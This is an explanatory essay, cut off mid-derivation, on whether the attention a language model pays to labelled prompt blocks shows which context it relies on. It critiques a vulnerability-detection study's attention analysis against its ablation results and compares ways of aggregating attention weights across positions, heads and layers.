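# Attention shares across prompt blocks as evidence of which context a language model relies on

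## What is an attention weight, and what is a block's attention share?

An attention share is the fraction of a language model's attention that falls on one part of its prompt. Researchers compute shares when a prompt consists of several labelled stretches of text, or blocks, and they want to know which of them the answer depended on. *VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a model whether a piece of code has a security flaw. The prompt has four blocks: the source code, a description of the code's structure, passages from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and a model-written summary of what the code does. Adding up the attention on each block gives four numbers, and readers will naturally take the largest to mark the block the model relied on most. To judge that interpretation, they need to know that an attention weight is only one number, in one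 of many components, partway through a long calculation.

### How a prompt becomes a prediction

The models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Qwen3, a family of open models, has 151,669 entries, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

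*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes the model as keeping a running total at each position in the text. This total is a vector called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the vector has 2,880 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt ends by asking for a yes-or-no verdict, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" both come from that vector.

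Each layer has a feed-forward sublayer, which transforms the vector at each position separately, and an attention sublayer, which carries information from one position to another. In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so whatever the retrieved knowledge contributes to the verdict must pass through attention somewhere. This is the best reason to look at attention.

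A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If a prompt puts the source code before the knowledge passages, the model processes the code without access to the passages, but the vectors for the passages may already contain information about the code. A token's vector can therefore contain information about earlier tokens as well as the token itself.

### The attention formula

An attention sublayer contains several attention heads working in parallel. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with matrices that the model learned in training: a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries into a matrix $Q$, the keys into $K$ and the values into $V$, and the formula from Vaswani and colleagues is

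$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector.

For a given query position, the head computes a score for each permitted position by multiplying the query with that position's key, entry by entry, and summing the products. A high score means that the query and key match well. The head then divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, because long vectors produce large scores and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these would slow learning. The softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives the attention weights, which are positive for the permitted positions and sum to 1. Later positions have their scores set to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are zero.

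The last step applies the weights to $V$. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds them all up, and passes the sum through one more learned matrix $W_O$ into the residual stream. For query position $i$, with $a_{ij}$ as the weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ as the value vector there, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives an equivalent of this expression for what one head adds:

$$\left(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\right) W_O$$

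An attention weight determines how much of a position's value vector goes into the head's output. The weights and value vectors are computed with different matrices, and a value vector doesn't affect its own weight. A position can therefore have a large weight even when its value vector adds almost nothing to the output.

Qwen3-8B, the model whose attention Tang and colleagues examined, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads. With a 2,000-token prompt, a single query position at the end has about 2.3 million attention weights on the prompt's tokens.

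Some recent models depart from the textbook formula in ways that affect any attention share. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, which lets a head give almost no weight to any token, so the weights on the actual text can sum to less than 1. Attention layers in those models also alternate between full attention and a 128-token window, and in the windowed layers a block outside the window gets exactly zero weight, whatever it contains. In the hybrid architecture that *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) sets out, only one layer in four uses full attention. The other three compress the text so far into a summary of fixed size, and *TokenGate* (2026) points out that layers of this type have no attention weights. An attention share in a hybrid model therefore leaves out what these layers contribute, which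 can be large. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that removing the earliest such layer from several hybrid models cut accuracy at retrieving items from the prompt to 0.05 or less, even with every softmax layer still in place.

### A block's share, worked by hand

At one head, in one layer, from one query position $i$, the share of a block $B$ is the sum of the weights on the block's tokens:

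$$\text{share}(B) = \sum_{j \in B} a_{ij}$$

A made-up prompt has six tokens: a start marker, a code block ("strcpy", "buf"), a knowledge block ("overflow", "risk"), and the final word "Verdict", which is the query position. Queries and keys are four numbers long, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 2, and a raw score of 4 becomes a scaled score of 2. A real value vector has dozens of entries, but in this example it is a single number that measures how strongly the token pushes the answer towards "Yes" when the head gives it an attention weight of 1.

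| Token | Block | Scaled score | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | none | 2 | 7.39 | 0.333 | 0 |
| strcpy | code | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 | 2 |
| buf | code | 1 | 2.72 | 0.122 | 5 |
| overflow | knowledge | 1 | 2.72 | 0.122 | 1 |
| risk | knowledge | 2 | 7.39 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Verdict | none | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 | 0 |

The fourth column sums to 22.2, and dividing each entry by that total gives the weights. The code block's share is 0.045 + 0.122, or about 17%. The knowledge block's share is 0.122 + 0.333, or about 46%. Most of the remaining weight is on the start marker. This often happens in real models, where the first token can act as an "attention sink" that collects weight regardless of content.

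Because a share is a sum, a block with more tokens can get a larger share even if each token gets less weight. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) reports that as a target was repeated more often, the total attention on the repeated block grew in models that predict the next token, while the attention on each copy shrank. The 46% is also the figure for only one head. A real analysis has to combine a thousand or more such figures, and there are several defensible ways to do so, which can give different results.

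### Reliance is about what would happen otherwise

A model relies on a block if removing, hiding or altering the block would change the model's output. Unlike attention share, reliance is counterfactual, and the direct way to test it is to run the model again with the block changed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) similarly says that a set of tokens influences a response if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. The paper measures influence as the fall in the log-probability of the original response when the tokens are removed.

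We can try this on the six-token example. The head's output is 0.045 × 2 + 0.122 × 5 + 0.122 × 1 ≈ 0.82. Suppose the model answers "Yes" whenever the output is above 0.5. Attention masking hides a block by blocking attention to its tokens while leaving the text in place, and the softmax spreads the freed weight over the remaining tokens. Hiding the knowledge block, which has 46% of the attention, raises the weight on "buf" from 0.122 to 0.225 and the output to 1.29, so the answer stays "Yes" by a wider margin. Hiding the code block, which has only 17% of the attention, lowers the output to 0.15 and changes the answer to "No".

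I chose the numbers to make the point, of course.

A real model has many layers and heads, and masking a block in one place changes the queries, keys and values computed after it, so a block's attention share is an even less direct measure of its effect. Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention weights reflect one point in the computation, and the vectors they apply to may already have mixed in information from other parts of the input. A head that puts a large weight on a token in the knowledge block might be retrieving information that an earlier layer copied there from the code.

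A block's attention share can still sometimes show whether a model relies on that block. This has to be tested for each model and task, because the share is an intermediate quantity and reliance is an effect on the output. *Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) trained small transformers on lookup tasks where each prompt held 32 blocks with one stored record per block, so the records needed for the answer were known. When exactly one record mattered, masking its block changed the answer in 98% of the examples the model had solved, and masking a random other block changed it in none. The block with the needed record also received the most attention at the answer position 99% of the time.

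Two other tasks in the same study gave different results. In one, the prompt stored several values under the same key and only the last counted. Allchin took the smallest set of blocks that covered 90% of the attention at the answer position, and this set included at least one obsolete record in every example. In the other task, the model had to follow a chain from a first record to a second and from there to the value. Part of this work happened at earlier positions. For one of the trained models, a selector built to imitate the attention at the answer position kept both ends of the chain but always dropped the middle record. Accuracy was 37% with only the selected blocks visible, compared with 99% for a selector trained on the records known to matter. Allchin summarizes that attention "shows where the answer is read, not where it was computed."

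Allchin distinguishes a necessary block, which changes the answer when masked, from a sufficient set of blocks, which preserves the answer when everything else is masked. If two blocks state the same fact, either may be sufficient and neither necessary, so masking them one at a time would suggest that the model used neither. Reliance also depends on which output is measured. In the six-token example, masking the knowledge block changed the strength of the answer but not the answer itself.

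### Faithful, or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a prediction, and "plausibility" for how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. They worry about a case in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

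A chart in which retrieved security knowledge takes the largest share is plausible, since knowledge about weaknesses ought to help in finding them, but its plausibility is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They treat a heat map over the input, including an attention map, as a claim about which parts mattered more. Such a claim can be tested by erasing the parts ranked highest and checking whether the decision changes. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, which seems right for attention shares, since these did well on one of Allchin's tasks and badly on another.

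### Why people read shares as reliance anyway

Attention weights are appealing partly because the word "attention" suggests that a larger weight marks a more important input. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, calls this reading "abstract and ill-defined", but it is an easy one to make. For instance, *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) reports little attention on old search results and describes them as content the model "has largely stopped reading". The paper also has better evidence that the model relied little on those results, since hiding them often left accuracy intact.

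The other reason to use attention weights is that the model computes them anyway. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) puts the overhead of extracting them at almost nothing, whereas each removal test needs another run. That difference matters a lot when scoring hundreds of sentences in each of thousands of prompts, but little for a prompt with four blocks, where removing each block in turn takes four extra runs. Bastings and Filippova add that gradient-based methods, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each input token, need only one backward pass on top of the ordinary forward pass.

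Shares are also never negative, and once the analyst divides by the total over the chosen blocks, they sum to 100% whether or not the answer depended on any of those blocks. Effects can be negative and need not sum to 100%. In the six-token example, hiding the code lowers the output by roughly 0.7 and hiding the knowledge raises it by roughly 0.5, so the two effects can't be meaningfully shown as parts of a whole.

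## What did one study conclude from the attention paid to four prompt blocks?

Tang and colleagues built VulTriage because language models do badly at finding security flaws when given only the source code. They say models lose track of how data moves through a program, have only scattered security knowledge, and misread complicated logic. They added one block to the prompt for each of these problems.

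### The test

Tang and colleagues used the paired part of PrimeVul, a benchmark of real functions. Each pair consists of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. The two share at least 80% of their text, so a model can't do well just by noticing that code looks risky in general. The test set has 435 pairs, and the model answers Yes or No for each function separately. The main measure is the number of pairs with both answers right.

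VulTriage got 147 pairs right when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the verdicts. VulTrial, the best competing system on this measure, got 81 with the same model. Flipping a coin for each function would get about 109, so the test is hard, and VulTriage still got many pairs wrong. It classified 63.6% of the individual functions correctly.

### Where the four blocks come from

The prompt starts with Source Code, the function itself, followed by Control Info. To make Control Info, a program parses the function into three graphs (for syntax, execution order and data movement), trims them, and turns the remainder into sentences using fixed templates. One example in the paper is a short C function that copies some bytes after checking that the requested length is not too large. Its Control Info includes a line tracing the length parameter through the check to the copying call.

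The third block, Knowledge, contains entries from the weakness catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. GPT-4o guesses up to two kinds of flaw that the function might have, and a search engine uses those guesses to find up to two entries. Each entry has a name, a description and an example of vulnerable code. The fourth block, Explain, is GPT-4o's summary of what the function does, written under instructions not to decide whether the code is vulnerable. A list of things to consider and the request for a verdict follow the four blocks.

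All three added blocks derive from the source code. Control Info restates it, Explain summarizes it, and Knowledge contains the search results for a guess about it. The blocks therefore overlap, and when one is missing, the model can still try to work out the same information from the code.

### The attention analysis

Outsiders can't read GPT-4o's attention weights, so Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as a "transparent proxy model". They drew a random 30% of the test pairs and computed the attention on each block in layers 9 to 26 of the model's 36. They left out the outer layers to reduce the influence of representations close to the input and output. They divided the remaining 18 layers into early (9–14), middle (15–20) and late (21–26) groups.

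Tang and colleagues describe the attention to all four prompt blocks as non-trivial. Knowledge received the most overall, especially in the middle layers. Source Code and Explain received more in the early layers, and Control Info received relatively more in the late ones.

They infer from the overall ranking that security knowledge provides "important domain anchors for the final judgment". They take the pattern across layers to suggest that the model first attends to the code and its explanation, and that structural information is "more useful near the decision stage". More generally, they conclude that the model uses several sources of evidence and that the three added blocks complement each other.

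Some of this is doubtful even without further experiments, because a long enough block will receive some attention even if it's irrelevant. The study had no irrelevant block for comparison, so it's hard to know how much attention should count as non-trivial.

The evidence for the claim about the decision stage is incomplete because the "late" group ends at layer 26. The analysis leaves out the model's last nine or ten layers (depending on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1), which could matter a lot to the verdict.

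### What happened when blocks were missing

In the same paper, Tang and colleagues tested reliance more directly by removing each of the three added blocks in turn and measuring performance on 131 of the test pairs, or 262 functions. The table gives their accuracy and F1 scores, along with counts calculated from the rates they report. F1 combines precision, the fraction of flagged functions that are vulnerable, with recall, the fraction of vulnerable functions that the system flags.

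| Prompt | Accuracy | F1 | Functions right (of 262) | Pairs right (of 131) | Vulnerable functions caught (of 131) | False alarms (of 131) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four blocks | 0.6985 | 0.7358 | 183 | 55 | 110 | 58 |
| Without Explain | 0.5916 | 0.6559 | 155 | 42 | 102 | 78 |
| Without Control Info | 0.6298 | 0.6734 | 165 | 42 | 100 | 66 |
| Without Knowledge | 0.6336 | 0.6923 | 166 | 45 | 108 | 73 |

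Removing Explain reduced performance the most, with 28 fewer functions right. Removing Knowledge, the block with the most attention, reduced accuracy, F1 and correct pairs the least. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about anchors, and Tang and colleagues don't discuss the difficulty. They interpret both the ablation and the attention scores as showing that every block contributes.

I wouldn't make too much of the mismatch, though, because Control Info and Knowledge differ by only one function out of 262. GPT-4o also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to the choice of each token, so the same prompt can get a Yes on one run and a No on the next. Tang and colleagues mention no repeated runs of the ablation, so I'd treat these two blocks as tied on accuracy.

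The gap between Explain and Knowledge is larger, at 11 functions, but still not decisive. Tang and colleagues compared the full prompt with each shortened one using McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two systems differ in correctness. All three differences were statistically significant, with p below 0.001 for Explain and below 0.05 for the other two. But Tang and colleagues didn't compare the shortened prompts with each other. If the prompts without Explain and without Knowledge differed in correctness on 51 functions, split 31 to 20, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. So the ablation is decent evidence that each block helps, but weaker evidence about which helps most.

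The ranking also depends on which errors matter. Removing Knowledge made the system catch two fewer vulnerable functions and raise 15 more false alarms, while removing Control Info made it catch ten fewer and raise eight more false alarms. Someone who cares mostly about false alarms would therefore rank Knowledge above Control Info, although Explain would still come first. Knowledge seems to have helped mainly by stopping GPT-4o from flagging safe code, which is a bit surprising because the block contains examples of vulnerable code. This may be because the prompt asks the model to check whether the retrieved knowledge matches the code, and a poor match is a reason to answer No.

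Tang and colleagues never removed the source code, so one of the four blocks in the attention ranking has no ablation result. Removing it would be informative even though the question is about the code, because Control Info and Explain both describe the function, and GPT-4o might do better than chance with those alone. Since the code overlaps with the other blocks, keeping it in every prompt may also make the other results understate how much GPT-4o used each block. Better ablation designs can account for this overlap.

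### The attention and the verdicts come from different models

A more basic difficulty is that the ablation results come from GPT-4o and the attention results from Qwen3-8B. Perhaps Qwen3-8B relied mostly on Knowledge while GPT-4o relied mostly on Explain, in which case both results would be right. The mismatch is therefore poor evidence against attention shares, and the attention analysis is poor evidence about what drove VulTriage's verdicts. Tang and colleagues nevertheless generalize from one model to the other when they conclude that the added contexts help VulTriage integrate different kinds of information.

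They also don't report how well Qwen3-8B does on the task, which matters because a model can fail on PrimeVul without meaningfully using its input. When they fine-tuned CodeBERT, an older and much smaller code model, on the paired training data, it labelled all 870 test functions as vulnerable. If Qwen3-8B also answered Yes to nearly every function, a chart of its attention would look normal but would not show what evidence its verdicts were based on.

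A smaller test by Tang and colleagues gives the proxy some support. It used GPT-3.5 for the verdicts on functions in Kotlin, a programming language with little labelled vulnerability data. VulTriage reached an F1 of 0.57, against 0.44 for the best competing method, so the augmented prompt seems to help more than one model. That makes it more plausible that Qwen3-8B would benefit too. But a prompt can help two models for different reasons, and the Kotlin test didn't remove individual blocks, so it can't show which ones helped GPT-3.5.

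Running the ablation on Qwen3-8B itself would have been a better check, because the attention and the removal effects would at least have come from the same model. It would have taken 1,310 verdicts from a fairly small open model, since each of the 262 functions would be judged with the full prompt and with four versions that each lack one block.

### Similar readings in code research

Other code researchers have drawn comparable conclusions from less evidence. *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2024) describes a method called SEK, which has a model pick out and explain up to three key terms in a programming problem, then adds the explanations to the end of the prompt. SEK works well on several benchmarks. It raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 85.4% to 93.3%.

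To explain the gain, they looked at attention heatmaps for a single problem, "Write a function to find the nth nonagonal number". They removed its test cases to save computation and took the heatmaps from the last layer of a different model, Mixtral-8x22B. With the ordinary prompt, most of the attention went to the opening words and relatively little to "nonagonal". With SEK, the model gave some attention to the added keyword and explanation.

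This comparison could hardly have come out otherwise, because the explanation can't get attention in the ordinary prompt, where it doesn't appear, and has to get some once it's added. The heavy attention to the opening words may also just be an attention sink, and needn't mean that the model was overlooking "nonagonal".

The published version, *SEK* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025), nevertheless states in its abstract that further analysis "confirms" a shift of attention from rare keywords to their explanations. It also treats attention as a sign of importance elsewhere, describing the chosen keywords as semantically important because they receive higher attention scores while the model writes code. The same version has much better evidence that the explanations matter, and this evidence doesn't depend on attention scores. When Fan and colleagues removed the explanations from the enriched prompts,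 performance dropped substantially across different models.

In the thesis *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection*, Hannan (2026) used a different measure to study a prompt much like VulTriage's. The prompt contained the function to be judged and several labelled examples, which a search had picked for their similarity to that function. Hannan used Layer Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that scores tokens by adding up how sensitive the output is to them along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The method doesn't use attention weights, although Hannan asks whether the model is "attending to" the right tokens.

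In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, between 40% and 52% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens came from the examples. Fewer than 2% came from the vulnerable part of the code, even when the model answered correctly. Tokens from the vulnerable part ranked between 584th and 1,604th on average, depending on the dataset.

These results could mean that the model reached correct answers by comparing the function with the examples, or by some other shortcut. They could also mean that the scores are a poor guide to what the model used. Hannan cautiously concludes that the attributions "are not always grounded" in the vulnerable code. Changing the examples or the vulnerable lines and rerunning the model would help distinguish these explanations. The examples' 40% to 52% share should also be compared with their share of the prompt's tokens, since a block with half the tokens would get about half of the top 50 by chance.

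Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined six models, including GPT-4, and found that they consistently attended to different parts of a programming task than human programmers did. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this bears on plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a model may solve the problem differently from a person.

### What the ranking leaves open

Fan and colleagues at least specify one layer of one model, but it's hard to know exactly what the attention ranking in VulTriage measures. Tang and colleagues give no formula for their "attention scores", which could mean either the raw scores before the softmax or the weights after it. They also don't describe how they combined the heads in each layer, or whether they rescaled the results so that the four blocks sum to 100%. Rescaling would hide any attention on the start of the prompt and the instructions.

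The query position isn't stated either. Attention from the final position, where the model is about to give its verdict, is a natural choice for a question about the verdict. An average over every position in the prompt would be a quite different measure, and would depend on block order because fewer positions can attend to a later block.

The paper also doesn't mention any correction for length. The Knowledge block can contain two catalogue entries, each with its own code example, so it may be long in many prompts. If the scores are sums over tokens, some or all of its lead could come from its length. The paper links to a public code repository, which may contain these details.

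## How are weights combined into one number per block?

An attention weight has four coordinates: the query position, the position that receives the attention, the head and the layer. Write $a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$ for the weight on position $j$ from query position $i$, at head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The usual first step is to add up the weights on a block $B$:

$$m_B^{(\ell,h)}(i) = \sum_{j \in B} a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

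This still leaves a separate total for every query position, head and layer. Combining these totals into one number per block takes several more decisions, most of which can change which block ranks first.

### Query positions

For a yes-or-no verdict, the simplest choice is the last position of the prompt, $i = n$, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from there. The share at this position measures only which blocks the heads drew on directly when the model produced that word. It leaves out information that earlier positions had already collected from the blocks, which was the problem in Allchin's chain task.

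For an answer of $T$ tokens, an analyst can average over the positions that predict them:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_B^{(\ell,h)}(n+t-1)$$

The last term is $n+T-1$, not $n+T$, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. This matters most for short answers. If the whole answer is "Yes", the attention at the position of "Yes" helps predict the token that follows it.

An average over the answer also depends on the answer's length, since earlier answer tokens can receive attention too. In *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, Tian and Zhang (2025) measured the user prompt's share of the total attention on the prompt and generated code. They tracked this share in five code models over the first 400 tokens of output and found that it fell as the code grew. They suggest that this dilution is an important cause of coding errors, but some of the fall is arithmetic.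 If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token prompt would receive all of it at the start and a third of it after 400 tokens of code.

The remaining option is to average over every position in the prompt:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_B^{(\ell,h)}(i)$$

Averaging over all query positions shows how attention is distributed while the model processes the whole prompt, including attention from one block to another. This average strongly favours blocks near the start. In a 1,000-token prompt with two 500-token blocks, suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over all the positions it can attend to. From the last position, each block gets 50% of the weight. Averaged over all positions, the first block gets about 85%, because the first 500 query positions can't attend to the second block.

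Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention*, used a partial correction when they compared code models' attention with eye-tracking data from 25 developers. They scored each token by the average weight it receives from only the positions that can attend to it. In the two-block example, this lowers the first block's share to about 65%. The first block still leads because early positions divide their attention among few tokens, so each token gets a large weight.

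The name a paper gives its measure doesn't show which of these it computed. Several papers use "attention mass" for a block total like $m_B$, but *TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) uses it for the average weight that a generated token receives from the tokens after it. Its formula divides every token's total by the same number, so late tokens score lower simply because fewer tokens follow them.

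Positions can also be pooled by taking the maximum or minimum. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compared both with the mean for a related quantity, how widely each head spreads its attention. The paper used this spread to predict whether an answer was correct, and the mean did best or tied for best. For Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the mean scored 0.95, the maximum 0.87 and the minimum 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

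### Sum or mean over a block's tokens

Suppose a prompt has 400 tokens of code, 200 of control information, 1,000 of retrieved knowledge and 100 of explanation. At the chosen query position, the blocks receive 0.08, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.06 of the attention, in that order, and the other 0.60 goes elsewhere.

| Block | Tokens | Attention (sum) | Mean per token | Share of the four blocks' attention | Share of their tokens | Ratio of the two shares |
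|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 400 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 20% | 23.5% | 0.85 |
| Control | 200 | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 15% | 11.8% | 1.28 |
| Knowledge | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 50% | 58.8% | 0.85 |
| Explanation | 100 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 15% | 5.9% | 2.55 |

Summing puts knowledge first by a wide margin. The per-token mean, $m_B/|B|$, puts explanation first and leaves knowledge level with code at the bottom.

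The last column divides a block's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

$$E_B = \frac{m_B \,/\, \sum_{C} m_C}{|B| \,/\, \sum_{C} |C|}$$

where $C$ runs over all the blocks. *EWAM* (2026) applies this ratio to a model that controls a robot, and calls it enrichment. A value above 1 means that the block receives more attention than it would if every token received the same amount. The ratio always ranks the blocks in the same order as the per-token mean, because it is that mean multiplied by a constant.

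The constant depends on which tokens count as the baseline. If the prompt also has 300 tokens of instructions and formatting, for a total of 2,000, the ratios measured against the whole prompt become 0.4 for code, 0.6 for control, 0.4 for knowledge and 1.2 for explanation. The order is the same, but control drops from above average to below average.

*When Language Overrules* (2025) defines two measures for models that take text along with images, audio or other input. The Attention Efficiency Index compares the text's share of the attention with its share of the tokens. The Modality Dominance Index compares the average attention on a text token with the average on a non-text token.

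Length correction doesn't always change the conclusion. In the robot model, attention shifts with depth from the current camera image to predicted future frames, which have twice as many tokens. The future frames overtake the image at layer 13 by raw totals and at layer 14 after correction. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) reports that video drew only a quarter as much attention as audio at layer 2 despite having more tokens, so length couldn't explain the gap.

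The sum of its tokens' attention weights gives the total weight behind a block's contribution to the head's output, so a thousand small weights can matter as much as one large one. The mean shows whether a typical token in the block receives unusually high weight.

A serious weakness of the mean is that filler lowers a block's score. If a catalogue entry has one crucial sentence and 900 tokens of boilerplate, its mean will be low even if the model attends strongly to that sentence. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found this kind of uneven attention in an instruction of about 1,850 tokens, where attention fell mainly on the opening task statement and the closing rule about format, with little on the criteria in between.

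The encoding of a block also affects its mean attention per token. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* compared the same passages as text and as speech, which takes many more tokens. In one Qwen model, the text version received 9.2 times as much attention per token as the speech version. A ranking by per-token mean would put the text far ahead of a recording of the same words. So it makes sense to report the sum, the mean and the token counts, and to be wary of any ranking that holds for only the sum or only the mean.

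### Heads

The mean over the $H$ heads in a layer is

$$\bar{m}_B^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} m_B^{(\ell,h)}$$

Summing over heads ranks the blocks the same way as averaging, since each block's total is $H$ times its mean. Taking the maximum, $\max_h m_B^{(\ell,h)}$, can give a very different ranking. Suppose one head out of 32 puts 0.90 of its weight on the control block and 0.02 on knowledge, while each of the other 31 puts 0.02 on control and 0.20 on knowledge. Knowledge then has the higher mean, 0.19 against 0.05, but control has the higher maximum, 0.90 against 0.20.

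The mean measures how much attention a block gets across the layer, and the maximum shows whether any head concentrates on it. A single specialized head may retrieve the information that decides the answer, and averaging would hide it. But the maximum also picks up heads that concentrate on a block for unimportant reasons, and it is more likely to be extreme when there are more heads. The maxima for different blocks can come from different heads, so they don't add up to 1 and can't be read as shares of a whole.

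*Selecting What Matters* (2026) tested four ways of scoring tokens by attention, in a method that condenses each long document into a single vector for search. All four improved on the method without scores. Taking the maximum over all layers and heads worked best and averaging over them worked worst, which is some evidence that averaging loses useful information. But the paper tested how well the vectors worked, and the best score for building a vector may not be the best guide to which context a model relied on for an answer. Some researchers learn a separate weight for each head from data.

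### Layers

For a chosen set of layers $S$, the usual formula is another average:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S} \bar{m}_B^{(\ell)}$$

The choice of $S$ can greatly change a block's share. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* studied a model with 20 "virtual tokens" in its prompt, which are vectors learned in training rather than written words. These tokens received 25% of the attention at layer 7 but only 2% at the final layer. Blocking access to them returned the model's accuracy to what it was without them, so anyone who looked only at the final layer would have underestimated how much the model relied on them.

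A first-layer share describes attention between vectors that still mostly represent individual words. A last-layer share describes what the model adds at the final step, after earlier layers have moved information around. Middle layers are a reasonable place to look for retrieval from the prompt, but the analyst must decide where the middle begins and ends. Tang and colleagues, for instance, kept layers 9 to 26 of 36.

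In 2023, Kou and colleagues compared these options because researchers studying code models had no agreed method. Some used only the first layer, and others summed all layers. They tested five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters on 1,138 programming tasks. For each task, they summed the attention over heads and ranked the words by the total. They did this for the first layer, the last layer and all layers, and separately for attention while the model read the task and while it wrote the code. They then compared the top-ranked words with the words two programmers had marked as important. The table shows the average F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the two sets of words.

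| Layers | Top 5, reading | Top 5, writing | Top 10, reading | Top 10, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.6% | 26.9% | 42.7% | 43.4% |
| Last | 28.8% | 30.9% | 46.6% | 47.2% |
| All | 24.4% | 33.2% | 39.8% | 46.4% |

The last layer did best in three of these four columns, and the researchers recommended it for future work. Attention during writing matched the programmers' attention better than attention during reading did, especially with all layers included.

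The averages obscure large differences between models. For the top five words during reading, the last layer scored 28.6% and the first 9.0% in CodeGen, but the first layer scored higher in PolyCoder (36.4% to 20.3%) and InCoder (41.5% to 35.6%). Even by this measure, the best layer for one small code model was often not the best for another.

Agreement with programmers also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Others overlooked this distinction when they adopted the recommendation. Tian and Zhang used the last layer in their study of dilution and cited Kou and colleagues as having shown that it represents "the most accurate attention distribution".

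Paltenghi and colleagues had found something closer to the opposite. In their eye-tracking data, raw attention from the first layer predicted where developers would look next better than raw attention from the last layer. They suggest that later layers contain deeper semantic information that may not be apparent to developers. The two studies used different tasks and different human data, so both results can be right.

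More recent work hasn't settled on a layer either. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to decide which tokens should count most in training, and reports that the last layer worked and middle layers were unsuitable. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow one designated instruction and ignore others in the same prompt. They measured how much of the attention on instructions went to the right one, and the difference from a conventionally trained version was larger at an earlier layer than at the last. At layer 28 the share was 87%, against 38% for the conventional version. At the final layer, 39, it was 28% against 17%.

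Plotting one value per layer avoids having to choose among layers. A paper that must report a single number should at least show whether the blocks rank in the same order with a different choice of layers.

### The denominator

In the four-block example, the blocks together received 0.40 of the attention, and the rest went to the start of the prompt, the instructions and the formatting. The knowledge block received 0.20. Its share is 20% if the denominator includes all the attention, or 0.20/0.40 = 50% if it includes only the attention to the four blocks.

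One intermediate option is to remove the first token when it is an attention sink and rescale the remaining weights. If the sink has 0.45 of the weight and the knowledge block has 0.20, the knowledge block's share becomes 0.20/0.55, or 36%. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), which compares attention to images and text in medical models, sets the first token's weight to zero because it would otherwise distort the comparison.

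Rescaling the shares to sum to 100% across the blocks changes what each number means, but not how the blocks rank at a single head and query position. The 20% is the knowledge block's share of all the attention, while the 50% is its share of the attention that went to the blocks. A chart of the rescaled shares looks the same whether the blocks together received 90% of the attention or 2%.

When an analyst combines several layers, the denominator can change the ranking too, because it matters whether the division comes before or after the averaging. Suppose the blocks receive 0.10 of the attention in one layer, with 80% of that going to knowledge, and 0.60 in another layer, with 20% going to knowledge. Normalizing each layer first and then averaging gives

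$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\frac{\bar{m}_B^{(\ell)}}{\sum_C \bar{m}_C^{(\ell)}} = \frac{80\% + 20\%}{2} = 50\%$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Pooling the raw attention first gives

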